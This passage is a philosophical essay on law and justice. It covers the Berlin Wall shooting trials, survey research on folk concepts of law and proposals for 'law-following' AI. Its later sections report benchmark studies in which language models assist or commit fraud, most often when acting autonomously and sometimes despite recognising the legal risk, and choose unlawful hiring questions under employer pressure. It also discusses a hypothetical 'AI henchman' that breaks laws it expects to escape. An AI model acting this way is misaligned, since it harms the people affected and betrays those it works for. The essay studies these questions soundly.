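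On 1 December 1984 Michael-Horst Schmidt, who was twenty, was climbing a ladder against the Berlin Wall when two guards fired 52 rounds at him. One bullet hit him in the back. Prompt treatment would have saved him, but he did not reach a hospital for two hours. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only that they had used so much ammunition.

The guards relied on section 27 of East Germany's State Borders Act of 1982, which allowed them to shoot to prevent an imminent act that appeared to be a serious crime. East German courts usually treated an escape over the wall as a serious crime, and the country's highest court and chief prosecutor counted using a ladder as a "dangerous method". Under the Act, shooting was also the most extreme use of force, and guards had to spare life "as far as possible".

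A Berlin trial court convicted the guards in a way Hart might have approved of. It held that section 27, read with its own limits in mind, allowed aimed single shots at the legs but not bursts of automatic fire. It declined to set the section aside because it thought the case was not extreme enough to outweigh legal certainty.

The Federal Court of Justice, which had decided the informer case of 1952, upheld the convictions in November 1992 but thought this reading unrealistic. Section 27 required guards to spare life only as far as possible, and its wording allowed them to shoot a fugitive they could not stop any other way. As East German officials understood the law, the guards had complied with it. But the judges held that a law which justified such a shooting was too unjust to be valid. Wullweber reports in *Die Mauerschützen-Urteile* that a Berlin court had also appealed to a core of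 law above positive law in an earlier judgment against border guards.

The trial court avoided relying on a higher standard, but only by reading section 27 in a way that nobody at the wall had followed. The appeal judges described East German practice more truthfully, and so had to explain why it didn't excuse the guards. They relied on justice, yet in this case they came closer than the trial court to the candour Hart had asked for.

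Courts then convicted the men who had given the orders. Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, received seven and a half years and his deputy Fritz Streletz five and a half. Egon Krenz, the last Communist leader, received six and a half, according to Eggleston (2001). Kessler and Streletz argued that their acts had been lawful in East Germany, so their convictions violated Article 103(2) of the German constitution, which forbids punishing an act that was not punishable when it was committed.

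The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in October 1996. Its summary of the decision, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints lodged by former members of the National Defence Council* (1996), describes the ban on retroactive punishment as absolute. The ban normally protects even a person who relied on a legal excuse that lawmakers have since abolished. But the judges reasoned that people can trust criminal law this completely only where the legislature has to respect basic rights. Where a state goes beyond its own written law to encourage the most serious crimes, and gravely disregards human rights that all countries recognise, they said that this trust "must then stand back" and "positive law has to make way for justice".

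It is hard to see how a ban can be absolute and also give way. The judges could say that they made no exception because the ban had never covered excuses of this kind. Hart would probably have said that this hid the sacrifice. Still, the judges came close to what he wanted, because they named the principle at stake and explained why something else outweighed it.

The judges were more careful about ordinary soldiers. They reasoned that a serious breach of human rights does not prove that a young man the state has indoctrinated could recognise it as a crime. They upheld a guard's conviction only because killing an unarmed fugitive with continuous fire was so dreadful that even an indoctrinated person must have seen it was wrong.

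The leaders then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies a similar ban. *Victors' Justice* reports that the court's test is whether people could have known from the law, with the help of the courts' interpretation if necessary, what would make them criminally liable. Oxman and Rudolf (2001), in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany and K.-H. W. v. Germany*, note that the judges unanimously found the leaders' convictions compatible with the ban. The judges found that the killings had been offences under East Germany's own law, and that leaders who had encouraged a practice contrary to that law could not use the practice as a defence. The court reached the same result for an ordinary guard, with three of the seventeen judges dissenting.

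The courts' reasons divide as follows:

| Decision | Appeal to a standard above statute | Appeal to East Germany's law and treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin trial court, two guards | None; the case was not extreme enough | Section 27 did not permit automatic fire |
| Federal Court of Justice, two guards, 1992 | A law that justified the shooting was too unjust to be valid | East Germany should have read its law in line with human rights |
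| Berlin Regional Court, Kessler and Streletz, 1993 | The practice "flagrantly and intolerably infringed elementary precepts of justice" | The killings were murder under East Germany's Criminal Code |
| Federal Constitutional Court, 1996 | Positive law had to make way for justice | Orders had taken precedence over written law, contrary to treaty obligations |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2001 | Not needed for the ruling | The killings were already offences under East German and international law |

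The word "intolerably" in the 1993 judgment echoes Radbruch's formula. But every court that used a higher standard also gave a reason based on enacted law, perhaps because judges knew that a reader who rejected one argument might accept the other.

### Human rights as enacted law

Radbruch had no human rights treaty to cite in 1946, but by 1984 one applied to East Germany. It had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in November 1974, and so had promised other states that it would protect its people's lives and their freedom to leave. East Germany never made the Covenant part of its domestic law, but the Federal Court of Justice held in the leaders' case that this did not cancel the obligation. Hungary also cited the Covenant in September 1989, when it stopped enforcing an agreement to keep East Germans from travelling on to other countries.

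Treaties like this one let a judge condemn a statute without taking sides about natural law. A legal positivist can accept them as law because governments made them, and some writers now want to hold AI systems to them for similar reasons. The independent standard might seem to have become positive law, so that we no longer need to ask whether it exists apart from what governments have agreed to.

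The dates of the killings count against the view that the Covenant made them unjust. The judgment against Kessler covered seven deaths. Klaus Seifert stepped on a mine in 1971, another mine killed Hans-Friedrich Franck in 1973, and Wolfgang Vogler died in July 1974, four months before East Germany ratified the Covenant. On that view, Vogler's killing would have been a different kind of act from the later ones, but the court convicted Kessler of all seven. A German judgment on a 1966 shooting, which Chronik der Mauer has published, also refers to the view that an excuse for such killings is void because it offends against justice and internationally protected human rights. That court thought it would not be far-fetched to judge the shooting of deserting soldiers in the same way.

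The Covenant also leaves judges much to decide. It forbids governments to take life arbitrarily, and it allows some limits on freedom of movement. Kessler and Streletz pointed out that democracies also let police shoot at fleeing criminals, and the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that East Germany's written rules on firearms matched West Germany's. The court answered that in practice guards had no chance to weigh the fugitive's life against the reason for shooting. This is a good answer, but it assumes that keeping an unarmed man from emigrating isn't worth his life, and the Covenant contains no scale of values from which a judge could derive that.

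A defender of the constitutive claim also faces a difficulty if he says that the shootings were unjust because East Germany had broken its promise in the treaty. On Hobbes's theory, breaking a covenant injures only the parties to it, and the parties to the treaty were states. Shooting Schmidt would then have injured Hungary, among others, but only damaged Schmidt himself, in Hobbes's sense of those words. Few people would accept this, and it conflicts with the treaty's wording, which describes the rights as belonging to individuals.

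The ban on killing is better understood as what Aquinas called a conclusion from natural law. Governments have enacted it, which gives judges authority to apply it and lets victims bring cases. If all governments withdrew from the Covenant, victims would lose those advantages, but killing them would be no less unjust.

### What a court can show

These cases show that courts have sometimes needed a standard above statute. The Wiesbaden judges needed one to hold that the confiscations were void from the beginning. The appeal judges could not have denied the two guards their excuse by relying only on the law as East Germany had applied it. Even the trial court had to choose between two readings that fitted the words of section 27, and it chose the one that treated Schmidt's life as worth more than the border.

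Judges can need the concept of an independent standard of justice to reach their verdicts even if no such standard exists. European courts tried people for witchcraft for centuries, and sometimes examined the evidence with care, although nobody could do harm by magic.

Someone who makes the constitutive claim can explain the convictions without an independent standard. On this view, once the Federal Republic became sovereign in all of Berlin in 1990, its judges imposed its values and called them justice. If East Germany had absorbed West Germany instead, its judges might have convicted West German officials just as confidently. This explanation fits the timing of the trials better than it fits what the judges held. The Federal Court of Justice refused to say that West German criminal law had applied at the wall in 1984, and used that law only because it was more lenient than East Germany's.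 The judges claimed that the guards had no valid excuse on the night they fired, when the Federal Republic had no authority over them.

They may have been mistaken about that. But anyone who thinks positive law alone fixes what is just must decide how to read section 27 before saying whether the guards treated Schmidt unjustly. Most people don't think they need to read the State Borders Act to answer that question, and their certainty doesn't come from the judges' verdict.

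## What people judge to be just when the law is absent or bad

Since the 1970s, psychologists have interviewed children to test whether people need to know the law before they call an act wrong. In one preschool interview, a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy hit another child too hard said there was a rule against it. When the interviewer asked whether hitting would be all right if there were no rule, she said no, because the other child could get hurt and start to cry. She also knew of a rule against being noisy, but thought noise would be fine without it.

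Elliot Turiel and Larry Nucci, the American psychologists best known for this method, call hitting a moral wrong and noisiness a conventional one. More than 100 studies have found that preschoolers can make moral judgements of this kind, according to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*. Three-year-olds condemn hitting even if teachers or parents allow it and no rule forbids it, but they think calling a teacher by her first name is fine if she agrees. They treat forms of address much as Aquinas treated determinations, as matters that whoever is in charge may settle either way.

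In a 1993 study, Nucci and Turiel asked Amish and Mennonite children about rules they believed came from God. All said it would be all right to work on Sunday if the Bible didn't mention it, but more than 80 per cent said that hitting would still be wrong. Most also denied that a command from God would make stealing right, the same answer Leibniz gave to the Euthyphro question.

Hitting is a poor test of beliefs about justice, though, because an act can be cruel without being unjust. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 62 American four-year-olds about unfairness as well as hitting. The children rated acts on a nine-point scale from "very, very bad" to "very, very nice". They rated taking more chalk than another child about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school, and much less bad than hitting. The pattern was the same when the researchers said that both children had helped equally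 to carry the chalk outside.

The researchers also asked 30 of these children whether the acts they had called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. Most said no about hitting and taking more chalk, but also about the pyjamas, which Turiel's theory predicts they would let a teacher permit. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some four-year-olds stick to their first answer. Their refusal to defer to a teacher is therefore weak evidence that they have an independent standard of justice.

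### When custom or authority approves

Most of the early studies took place in North America. *Culture and Moral Development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987) compared people in Chicago with people in Bhubaneswar, an Indian temple town, on 39 kinds of behaviour. Brahmin children in Bhubaneswar thought one of the worst was for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father died. Indian participants regarded many rules about food, dress and mourning as binding and unalterable, and the study found little sign that they treated convention as a separate category. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the participants believed these acts did harm. Participants thought, for example, that a widow who ate fish would offend her dead husband's spirit.

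In *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 children and adults, rich and poor, in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about stories of offensive acts that harmed nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Well-off Americans mostly thought the family could do as it liked, while many poorer participants, especially in Brazil, said the act was wrong even where custom allowed it.

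Both studies challenge Turiel's view that people reserve this kind of judgement for harm, rights and justice, but neither supports the claim that law makes things just or unjust. People who think no custom could make it right to eat the dog treat more of morality as independent of human decisions than Turiel supposed.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, found evidence more favourable to the constitutive claim. They asked more than 1,500 people online about harmful acts that an authority or the custom of the time allowed. In one story, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. About half the participants accepted the whipping when the story was set 300 years ago, when it was common and legal, but only about one in ten accepted it on a modern ship. Participants may have judged the two cases differently for other reasons, such as supposing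 that earlier captains had no milder way to keep order at sea.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues tested the effect of authority more widely in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015). They read seven stories to 237 adults in small communities in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, in a Ukrainian village, and in Californian cities. The stories included a theft, a rape, a man beating his wife, and a man bribing a witness so that an innocent person was punished. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale, then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad". In four of the seven societies, they judged the acts significantly less harshly the second time. In the other three, the ratings moved the same way but not significantly. Participants in all seven were more lenient about acts that happened long ago or far away.

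The psychologists Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa disputed this interpretation, and Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues defended it in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016). Holbrook, Fessler and other colleagues later found the same pattern in Los Angeles and Seoul (*Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*). The finding is easy to overstate, because rating a theft as less bad is different from rating it as acceptable. Participants may also have treated the authority's opinion as evidence. If a respected elder says a theft was not bad, a listener may suppose the elder knows something about the victim.

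Statutes have a similar effect. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments on a total of 1,053 people in Canada. Participants read about acts in fictitious countries, such as burning a flag, hunting deer or abandoning a shopping cart. The researchers varied whether each act was illegal. Participants judged the same act more wrong when it was illegal, even if the person had broken the law unintentionally. In an experiment with 254 students, this held whether the law came from an elected government or from a totalitarian one that gave citizens no say.

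People who regard law as evidence of what is wrong should trust a totalitarian government's laws less, so the evidential claim does not explain this result very well. Perhaps participants associate illegality with wrongdoing without considering who made the law. But in the experiment with 321 people that also described local opinion, the law no longer had a significant effect when local people disagreed with it. Most of the examples were also acts about which people might have had no firm view, and nobody in these experiments had to judge a statute that ordered something terrible. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2021) found that information about punishment also affects how harmful people think an act was.

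### Whether people count a wicked statute as law

Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020), in *The Folk Concept of Law*, used a case closer to the confiscation of the minority's property. They told 218 students at Maynooth University in Ireland about Figuria, an imaginary state whose elected assembly has unlimited power to make law and whose constitution has no provisions on individual rights. The assembly, which believes in white supremacy, follows the correct procedure to pass a published statute that allows people to marry only within their own race.

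The students rated two statements from 1 to 7. They were divided on whether there is a sense in which the statute is law (average 4.16) and leaned toward agreeing that it is ultimately "not truly a law" (4.50). The researchers asked half of them whether the ban was immoral, and the average was 6.22. This last figure matters most for the constitutive claim, because the students condemned a statute that no higher law in Figuria forbade. Hobbes could accept even this result, because the question was about immorality and he would have called the ban iniquitous.

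The researchers then gave 172 other students a wider range of statutes, including one that took away women's property and one that sterilised people of below-average intelligence. Over both studies, 26 per cent of participants treated the wicked statute simply as law, 30 per cent thought it was law in one sense but not in a deeper one, 35 per cent thought it was not law at all, and the rest gave answers that made no clear sense. In a third study, 300 people from the political left and right considered statutes on divisive subjects such as assisted suicide and drug use, and 57 per cent treated these simply as law. Similarly, under Radbruch's formula, an unjust statute is still law unless the injustice is extreme.

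The wording of the questions may have exaggerated this result. Asking what it "really means" to be a law suggests that there is a deeper meaning. Even for harmless statutes, such as one authorising random tax audits, the students' average agreement that the statute was not truly law was 3.74, close to the middle of the scale. The students may also have been judging Figuria by their own constitution, which protects individual rights.

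Flanagan and de Almeida (2024), in *Lawful, but Not Really*, tried to fix both problems by naming Figuria in every answer and letting people choose between "lawful", "not lawful", and lawful in one sense but ultimately not lawful at all. They adopted this format after a pilot test showed that a two-part question like the earlier one did not reliably pick out concepts with a deeper sense. Some of the 390 participants read that Figuria's legislature had lifted, or had never passed, a ban on a man's sexual violence against his wife. Others read about something trivial, such as driving on a licence more than a year old.

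The researchers estimate that people called the immoral conduct simply lawful 55 per cent of the time and the trivial conduct simply lawful 84 per cent of the time. People gave the mixed answer 36 per cent of the time for the immoral conduct and 10 per cent for the trivial. They gave it about as often when there had never been a ban as when the legislature had lifted one. Cicero said much the same about Tarquinius's rape of Lucretia.

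Many participants disagreed with Cicero, and 41 per cent of those who read about immoral conduct answered "lawful" every time. They may still have thought that the husband treated his wife unjustly. Hart and Bentham would also have answered "lawful" while condemning both the husband and the legislature.

Researchers have also tested whether people accept Fuller's principles, such as that laws should be public, clear and consistent. In *Fuller and the Folk*, Donelson and Hannikainen (2020) surveyed 242 American adults without legal training and 73 members of bar associations. In one experiment, 104 of the lay participants considered whether laws must meet these requirements, and they sided with Fuller 67 per cent of the time. When they judged specific examples, such as a highway with a maximum speed of 80 kilometres an hour and a minimum of 85, they sided with him only 21 per cent of the time,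 mostly saying that such rules were truly laws.

Flanagan and de Almeida gave 299 people similar examples, but let them answer that a statute was law in one sense and not in another. Participants called the defective statutes simply laws in only 26 per cent of their answers. The two studies used different examples, but the added option probably explains much of the gap between their results. Even when a statute had no defects, participants denied that it was fully a law in 46 per cent of their answers, perhaps because they suspected a trick.

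In the largest study of this kind, *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues surveyed 3,054 people in eleven countries, including Brazil and Cambodia. Participants asked about actual laws said 54 per cent of the time that these laws observe Fuller's principles. Other participants, asked about possible laws, said 81 per cent of the time that laws could not violate the principles. These answers conflict, since any violation that actually happens must be possible. The difference appeared in every country, though it was small in India and the United Kingdom. Participants who read the "could" version reported thinking more about what laws ought to be like, so part of the explanation may be that they took "could not" to mean "should not".

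Moral views also affect how people apply rules they accept as law. In six experiments with 2,473 people, Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues (2023) found that participants departed from a rule's literal meaning partly because of what they thought of its purpose and of the person accused. Participants kept closer to the text when they had time to reflect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* distinguishes studying a concept from studying the thing it is a concept of. Surveys are good evidence about concepts, and they show that many people don't use "wrong" to mean "illegal", which makes it hard to defend the constitutive claim as an account of what ordinary speakers mean. But surveys can't show what justice is. In 1958, Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A survey about Figuria's ban might have had very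 different results then, but few people would conclude that the ban would have been just.

### Cattle in Shasta County

Hobbes also predicted that people can't rely on one another without a power to enforce their agreements. The American legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes a useful test of this in *Order without Law* (1991). In the early 1980s he interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, in rural northern California, about cattle that strayed onto other people's land. In parts of the county called open range, a cattle owner generally did not have to pay for damage his animals did on unfenced land, but in closed range he had to pay even if he had been careful.

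This difference hardly affected how neighbours settled disputes, though Ellickson had expected it to. In both areas, people thought a good neighbour keeps his cattle in and makes up for any damage they do. A rancher who heard that his cow was in someone's garden would usually apologise and fetch it. The neighbour would put up with a small loss, because she expected the rancher to do her a favour later. If he ignored her complaints, she might gossip about him, then threaten to harm the animal, and occasionally carry out the threat. Neighbours hardly ever sued each other over stray cattle, and many did not know what the law was.

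In open range, then, people believed that a cattle owner owed his neighbour something the law did not require him to pay, and they usually acted on this belief. Their practice resembles the conventions Hume described, and it is a good counterexample to the idea that people recognise and honour a duty only if the state enforces it. It does not prove that the cattle owner really owed anything, since a community can also keep up an unjust custom without the law.

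The study is weaker evidence against Hobbes, because the ranchers did not live in a state of nature. The county recorded who owned which land, and the police would have come if a quarrel over a cow had ended in a shooting. Hobbes could say that neighbours trusted one another with small debts because the government had already removed the larger dangers. The neighbours had also dealt with each other for years and knew one another's reputations. When a motorist from elsewhere hit a cow on the road, the dispute was much more likely to involve insurers and lawyers.

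Informal pressure sometimes failed even among neighbours. One rancher with a large herd let his cattle wander for years and did not seem to care what people said. His neighbours eventually petitioned the county to turn the area into closed range, so that he would be legally responsible for the damage his cattle caused.

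## The case for making law the standard for AI behaviour

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems should behave when a user asks for something harmful or an instruction leaves a question open. Some set this out in a document called a model specification or constitution. To train a model to follow it, they have people or other AI systems score the model's outputs against the document, then adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) complain that companies write these rules themselves, often with little public scrutiny. They and several other legal scholars think positive law should supply much of the content instead.

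Suppose the manager of an American firm with fifty employees is hiring a bookkeeper to work from home. He asks an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions, to write the interview questions. He wants to know whether applicants have small children, because he thinks parents miss deadlines.

Intent-alignment means that an AI system does what the person it acts for intends, so an intent-aligned agent puts a question about childcare on the list. Law-alignment means that the system also follows legal constraints the person can't override. A law-aligned agent leaves out the childcare question, because federal employment law restricts such questions, but writes the rest of the list as the manager asked. Value-alignment means that the system follows moral constraints the person can't override, which the developer usually chooses. A value-aligned agent would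 probably leave out the childcare question too, but it might also refuse to include a lawful question about why an applicant left college, if the developer thought the question unfair to people who had run out of money.

### Loyal agents that keep to the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want AI agents to be loyal to their principals, the people they act for, "but only within the bounds of the law". Such an agent would refuse an illegal order and would not use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) use the term "law-following AI" for this kind of agent, the policy of requiring it, and the study of both.

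O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about the alternative, an "AI henchman". A henchman is also loyal, but it treats legal penalties as just another risk to its principal. It avoids crimes that the police would probably detect and wrongs for which its principal would have to pay damages, but it breaks the law when it expects to get away with it. Hobbes's Foole reasoned the same way, as did the man in Cicero's example who leaves a traveller's gold alone only because someone might find out. O'Keefe and his co-authors think there may be a market for henchmen, since some people will pay for an assistant with no scruples.

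Holding principals liable for what their agents do would discourage some of this, but it works badly where the principal is the state. Suppose a prison warden deceives the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's treatment. In the United States the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages even if it is immune from suit. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, the staff didn't know what was happening, and the state is immune. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy an agent in such a post without first demonstrating that it follows the law.

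A government could also avoid the problem by not using AI agents. The authors are sceptical of this, because citizens would lose the benefits, officials may need AI agents to monitor private AI systems, and rival governments might use them anyway. They also think that reliably lawful agents would leave the police with less to investigate, and so fewer occasions to search people's private affairs.

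The proposal doesn't require agents to obey every law perfectly. The authors care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs such as negligence. They would consider letting an agent take an action that might turn out to be illegal, and they are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond government and other high-stakes work. Some developers have already given their models similar guidance. In its February 2025 model specification, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable laws, and in its 2023 constitution, Anthropic told its model to prefer responses less associated with illegal activity.

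Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into computer code, which works better for a speed limit than for a duty to take reasonable care. Current AI systems can read statutes and judgments without such translation, look up changes, and ask a lawyer when a case is hard, so it is now realistic to train an agent to follow the law in general instead of giving it a fixed list of rules.

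### Why law and not the developer's values

In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers in 1943, and refused to draw a white couple though it drew couples of other races. Google had been trying to make its pictures more varied. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products, and studies of what chatbots say about politics have placed them on the centre left. Critics on the left had complained of other biases. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that people of any political persuasion have reason to worry when a small group of developers chooses values for everybody. They don't try to settle which values would have been right.

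Their main argument for law is that, in a republic, it has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". An American statute has to pass legislative bodies that answer to different electorates, and courts can strike it down if it violates constitutional rights. This resembles Waldron's argument that majority voting gives each person a say. Hardly anyone outside a company has a say in its model specification. They limit the claim to republics, and the argument gives little support to law in countries where nobody can vote.

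The paper gives three further reasons. People broadly agree that law is found in constitutions, statutes, regulations and judgments, but they don't agree on where to find ethics. Legal rules are usually more clearly worded than moral ones. And courts can authoritatively settle disputes about what a law means.

The legal phrase "take reasonable care" is no more precise than "be considerate", but it is easier to apply, mainly because judges have already applied it to thousands of cases. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) provides some evidence that law is also easier to check. The researchers judged simulated AI agents by both European Union law and the usage policies of the companies that made the models. A compliance lawyer could correct the legal verdicts, but the researchers had no comparable way to check the verdicts based on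 usage policies, because the policies are hedged and ignore complications. This suggests that law is clearer than what developers write, which is the relevant comparison here. It doesn't show that law is clearer than ethics, because a usage policy is a commercial document and not a moral theory.

Courts offer an agent limited help while it is working. The agent has to write the manager's interview questions this afternoon, but a judge may not rule on them until two years after the interview. The agent must therefore predict how a court would rule, as a careful employer does.

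Law-alignment also has a drawback. An image generator that obeyed the law and otherwise did what users asked would have drawn the soldiers accurately, but it would also have drawn many cruel pictures that no law forbids. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept this, and say that law need not be the only constraint and that agents may do their own moral reasoning. They claim only that law should be the main focus when intent-alignment isn't enough. In a footnote they go further and suggest that legal constraints would solve most of the problems value-alignment is meant to solve. That depends on how much of the harm AI agents could do is already illegal, which they don't try to measure.

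### Which claim about law and justice the proposal needs

The proposal depends only on the practical claim that law should guide conduct even where it may be mistaken about justice, not on the constitutive claim that law makes things just or unjust. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes compels people to act immorally. They want an agent to behave rather like the land registry clerk who recorded transfers he thought unjust.

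The practical claim is in one way more plausible for AI agents than for clerks. A registry has many clerks with different consciences, and they are unlikely all to make the same moral mistake on the same day. A developer may run a million copies of one model, and if the model has picked up a mistaken moral conviction, every copy will act on it. Raz's test, whether someone would do better by following an authority than by trusting their own judgement, also favours law at present, because nobody can yet vouch for an AI system's moral judgement. This reason will weaken if the judgement improves and people find ways to check it. Waldron's reason won't, since even a wise agent would be deciding for people who hadn't agreed to let it decide. (Whether either reason covers a statute as bad as the confiscation of the minority's property is a harder question.)

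Some versions of the proposal also rely on the evidential claim. The idea that machines should obey laws goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's robot stories. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society hasn't done so. The modern proposal took shape around 2022, when O'Keefe published informal posts on law-following AI and John Nay was developing the argument of *Law Informs Code* (2023). Nay called law "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed", though he acknowledged that it also reflects who holds power. On this view, an AI system can study law to learn what people care about.

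This claim is about what people value, which can differ greatly from what is just. The confiscation statute, for example, would be excellent evidence of what the majority wanted but very poor evidence of what the families were due.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) also treats law as something to learn from. He says earlier writers thought of law as an umpire who calls fouls, and he wants it to serve as a coach. In his example, someone tells an AI assistant to book the best hotel room in Speedway, Indiana, on 30 May 2027, the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best room available costs 1,000 dollars. The assistant has to stay within its authority, know whom it is working for, work out what the user wants, and avoid wronging anyone else.

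Boeglin thinks law already contains solutions to all four problems. Rules on authority would keep the assistant from making a booking the user hadn't authorised. The duty of loyalty would stop it from choosing a worse room because its developer earned a commission. Contract law has ways of interpreting instructions using past dealings and common commercial practice, which would help the assistant work out what the user meant by "best". Criminal law forbids blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

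These suggestions don't depend much on the authority of the law. If Indiana repealed the duty of loyalty, the duty would still be a good rule for assistants, because it draws on centuries of experience with dishonest agents. The example of Boeglin's coach therefore supports learning from law even where the practical claim gives no reason to obey it.

Kolt and colleagues, who include both O'Keefe and Boeglin, bring these strands together under the name "legal alignment". They distinguish three ways to draw on law: using the content of legal rules, borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation, and using legal concepts as a blueprint for trustworthy systems. They call legal alignment "a critical lower bound" that complements other approaches, which implies that an AI system could obey every law and still behave badly. They decline to choose between Hart, Raz and other legal philosophers, and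 they don't need to, because people who disagree about what law is can still agree that AI systems should be aligned with it.

### One hiring request, several laws

A designer who wants an agent to follow the law still has a lot to decide. Suppose the manager's firm is in Ohio, the agent's developer is in California, the servers are in Ireland, and one of the applicants lives in Germany.

The designer first has to settle whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the agent operates, where the servers are, where the developer or user lives, or where the people affected live. The servers' location would be a bad test, since a developer could move them to whichever country had the weakest laws. Applying the law where the affected people live protects the German applicant better, and European data protection law can in any case reach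 American firms that handle the data of people in Europe. But then the agent has to find out where each applicant lives. It could apply whichever country's rule is stricter, though this fails if one country requires the firm to keep a record that another requires it to delete.

The designer must next choose which areas of law to include. Employment law covers the agent's questions, data protection law covers the answers, and copyright law matters if the agent copies its questions from a commercial test. If the designer included only the laws that O'Keefe and his co-authors consider most important, the agent might still ask about childcare, because the restriction on that question comes from employment statutes, not from criminal, constitutional or basic tort law.

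The agent also needs a method of interpretation. It might replace the childcare question with "Can you work late in the last week of every month?" The wording is harmless, so a reader who goes by the words alone would allow it, but one who goes by the purpose of the law would also consider the manager's motive, which is to avoid hiring parents. Lawyers disagree about such cases. For *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had nine American attorneys check a bank of interview questions, and the attorneys disagreed mainly about whether asking a question was itself a violation or only evidence that the employer meant to discriminate.

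Finally, the designer has to decide how strict the agent should be. An agent that drops every question a lawyer might challenge will give the manager a short and useless list. If the agent instead accepts questions that each have a 90 per cent chance of being lawful, a list of 25 will contain two or three unlawful ones on average.

If the developer makes all these choices, the complaint about developers' values still partly applies. But the developer has less freedom than if it wrote a moral code from scratch, and a legislature or court can overrule individual choices.

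### Laws that do not yet bind AI systems

One objection is that AI systems currently have no legal duties. Employment law, for example, binds the firm and perhaps the manager, but not the AI agent, so it is unclear what a law-following agent would be following.

Kolt and colleagues answer that an agent can follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human. Such an agent would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, whether or not the law of fraud covers software. Recent statutes in California and New York similarly refer to the risk that an AI model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

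Holding an agent to the laws that apply to a human tells it what to do in most cases, but designers would still have to specify what kind of human. A person without a licence may commit an offence by practising medicine or law. An agent treated as unlicensed must refuse much useful work, while one treated as licensed has a status that no professional body gave it.

O'Keefe and colleagues would change the law to place duties directly on AI agents. They call an entity with duties a "legal actor", which need not be a legal person or have any rights. Rights and duties don't always go together, since young children have many rights and few duties. They think an entity can have duties if it can reason about them and change its behaviour accordingly. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, they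 think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that the one historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model, and they wonder whether people could withhold rights from AI agents forever.

Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for instance, normally requires an intent to deceive. Proponents argue that an intention may consist largely of a disposition to do what furthers some end and avoid what frustrates it, and that people can look for such a disposition in a machine without deciding whether it has experiences.

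Placing a legal duty on an AI agent changes nothing unless someone has already built the agent to respond to law, which is a practical version of the problem that Cudworth found in laws commanding obedience. The proposal therefore depends on duties for the people who develop, deploy or use AI agents, such as a duty to take reasonable care that an agent follows the law. Those people are already subject to law, so the objection loses much of its force. Duties for the agents themselves would still help identify when something has gone wrong. Without them, an agent could deceive a customer on its own initiative without anyone committing fraud, because the agent would have no duty and its owner no intention to deceive.

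### Whether agents keep to the law

A more serious objection is that the choice of standard matters less than getting an AI to follow any standard at all. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues that this is the hard part, whether the standard is legal or moral. O'Keefe and his co-authors largely agree that it is difficult. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI agent will do what its principal intends, so even a principal who wants a lawful agent may not get one.

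*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) measured how often 20 language models assisted or committed fraud in 159 scenarios taken from American court cases. Each scenario gave the model an opportunity to misstate or hide an important fact, such as a regulator's investigation that clients would want to know about, without instructing the model to do so. The models recommended fraud in 3.0 per cent of cases when advising a user, wrote fraudulent messages in 14.7 per cent when drafting for one, and committed fraud in 21.4 per cent when acting on their own. Rates for individual models ranged from almost zero to over 40 per cent, and some models went ahead despite recognising the legal risk. The rise with autonomy is a problem for the proposal, which is mainly about AI systems that act.

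Models make more unlawful choices under pressure from an employer. In the HireWatch tests, 18 models each chose 25 interview questions from a bank of 150 lawful and 50 unlawful ones. When a model saw only details of the job, at most 6.6 per cent of its choices were unlawful. The researchers then added a memo, such as one saying that the firm's insurer wanted candidates with no pre-existing medical conditions. Under the memos with the strongest effect, over 40 per cent of the least compliant models' choices were unlawful. Choosing at random would have given 25 per cent, so these models were picking unlawful questions because the memo made them seem useful.

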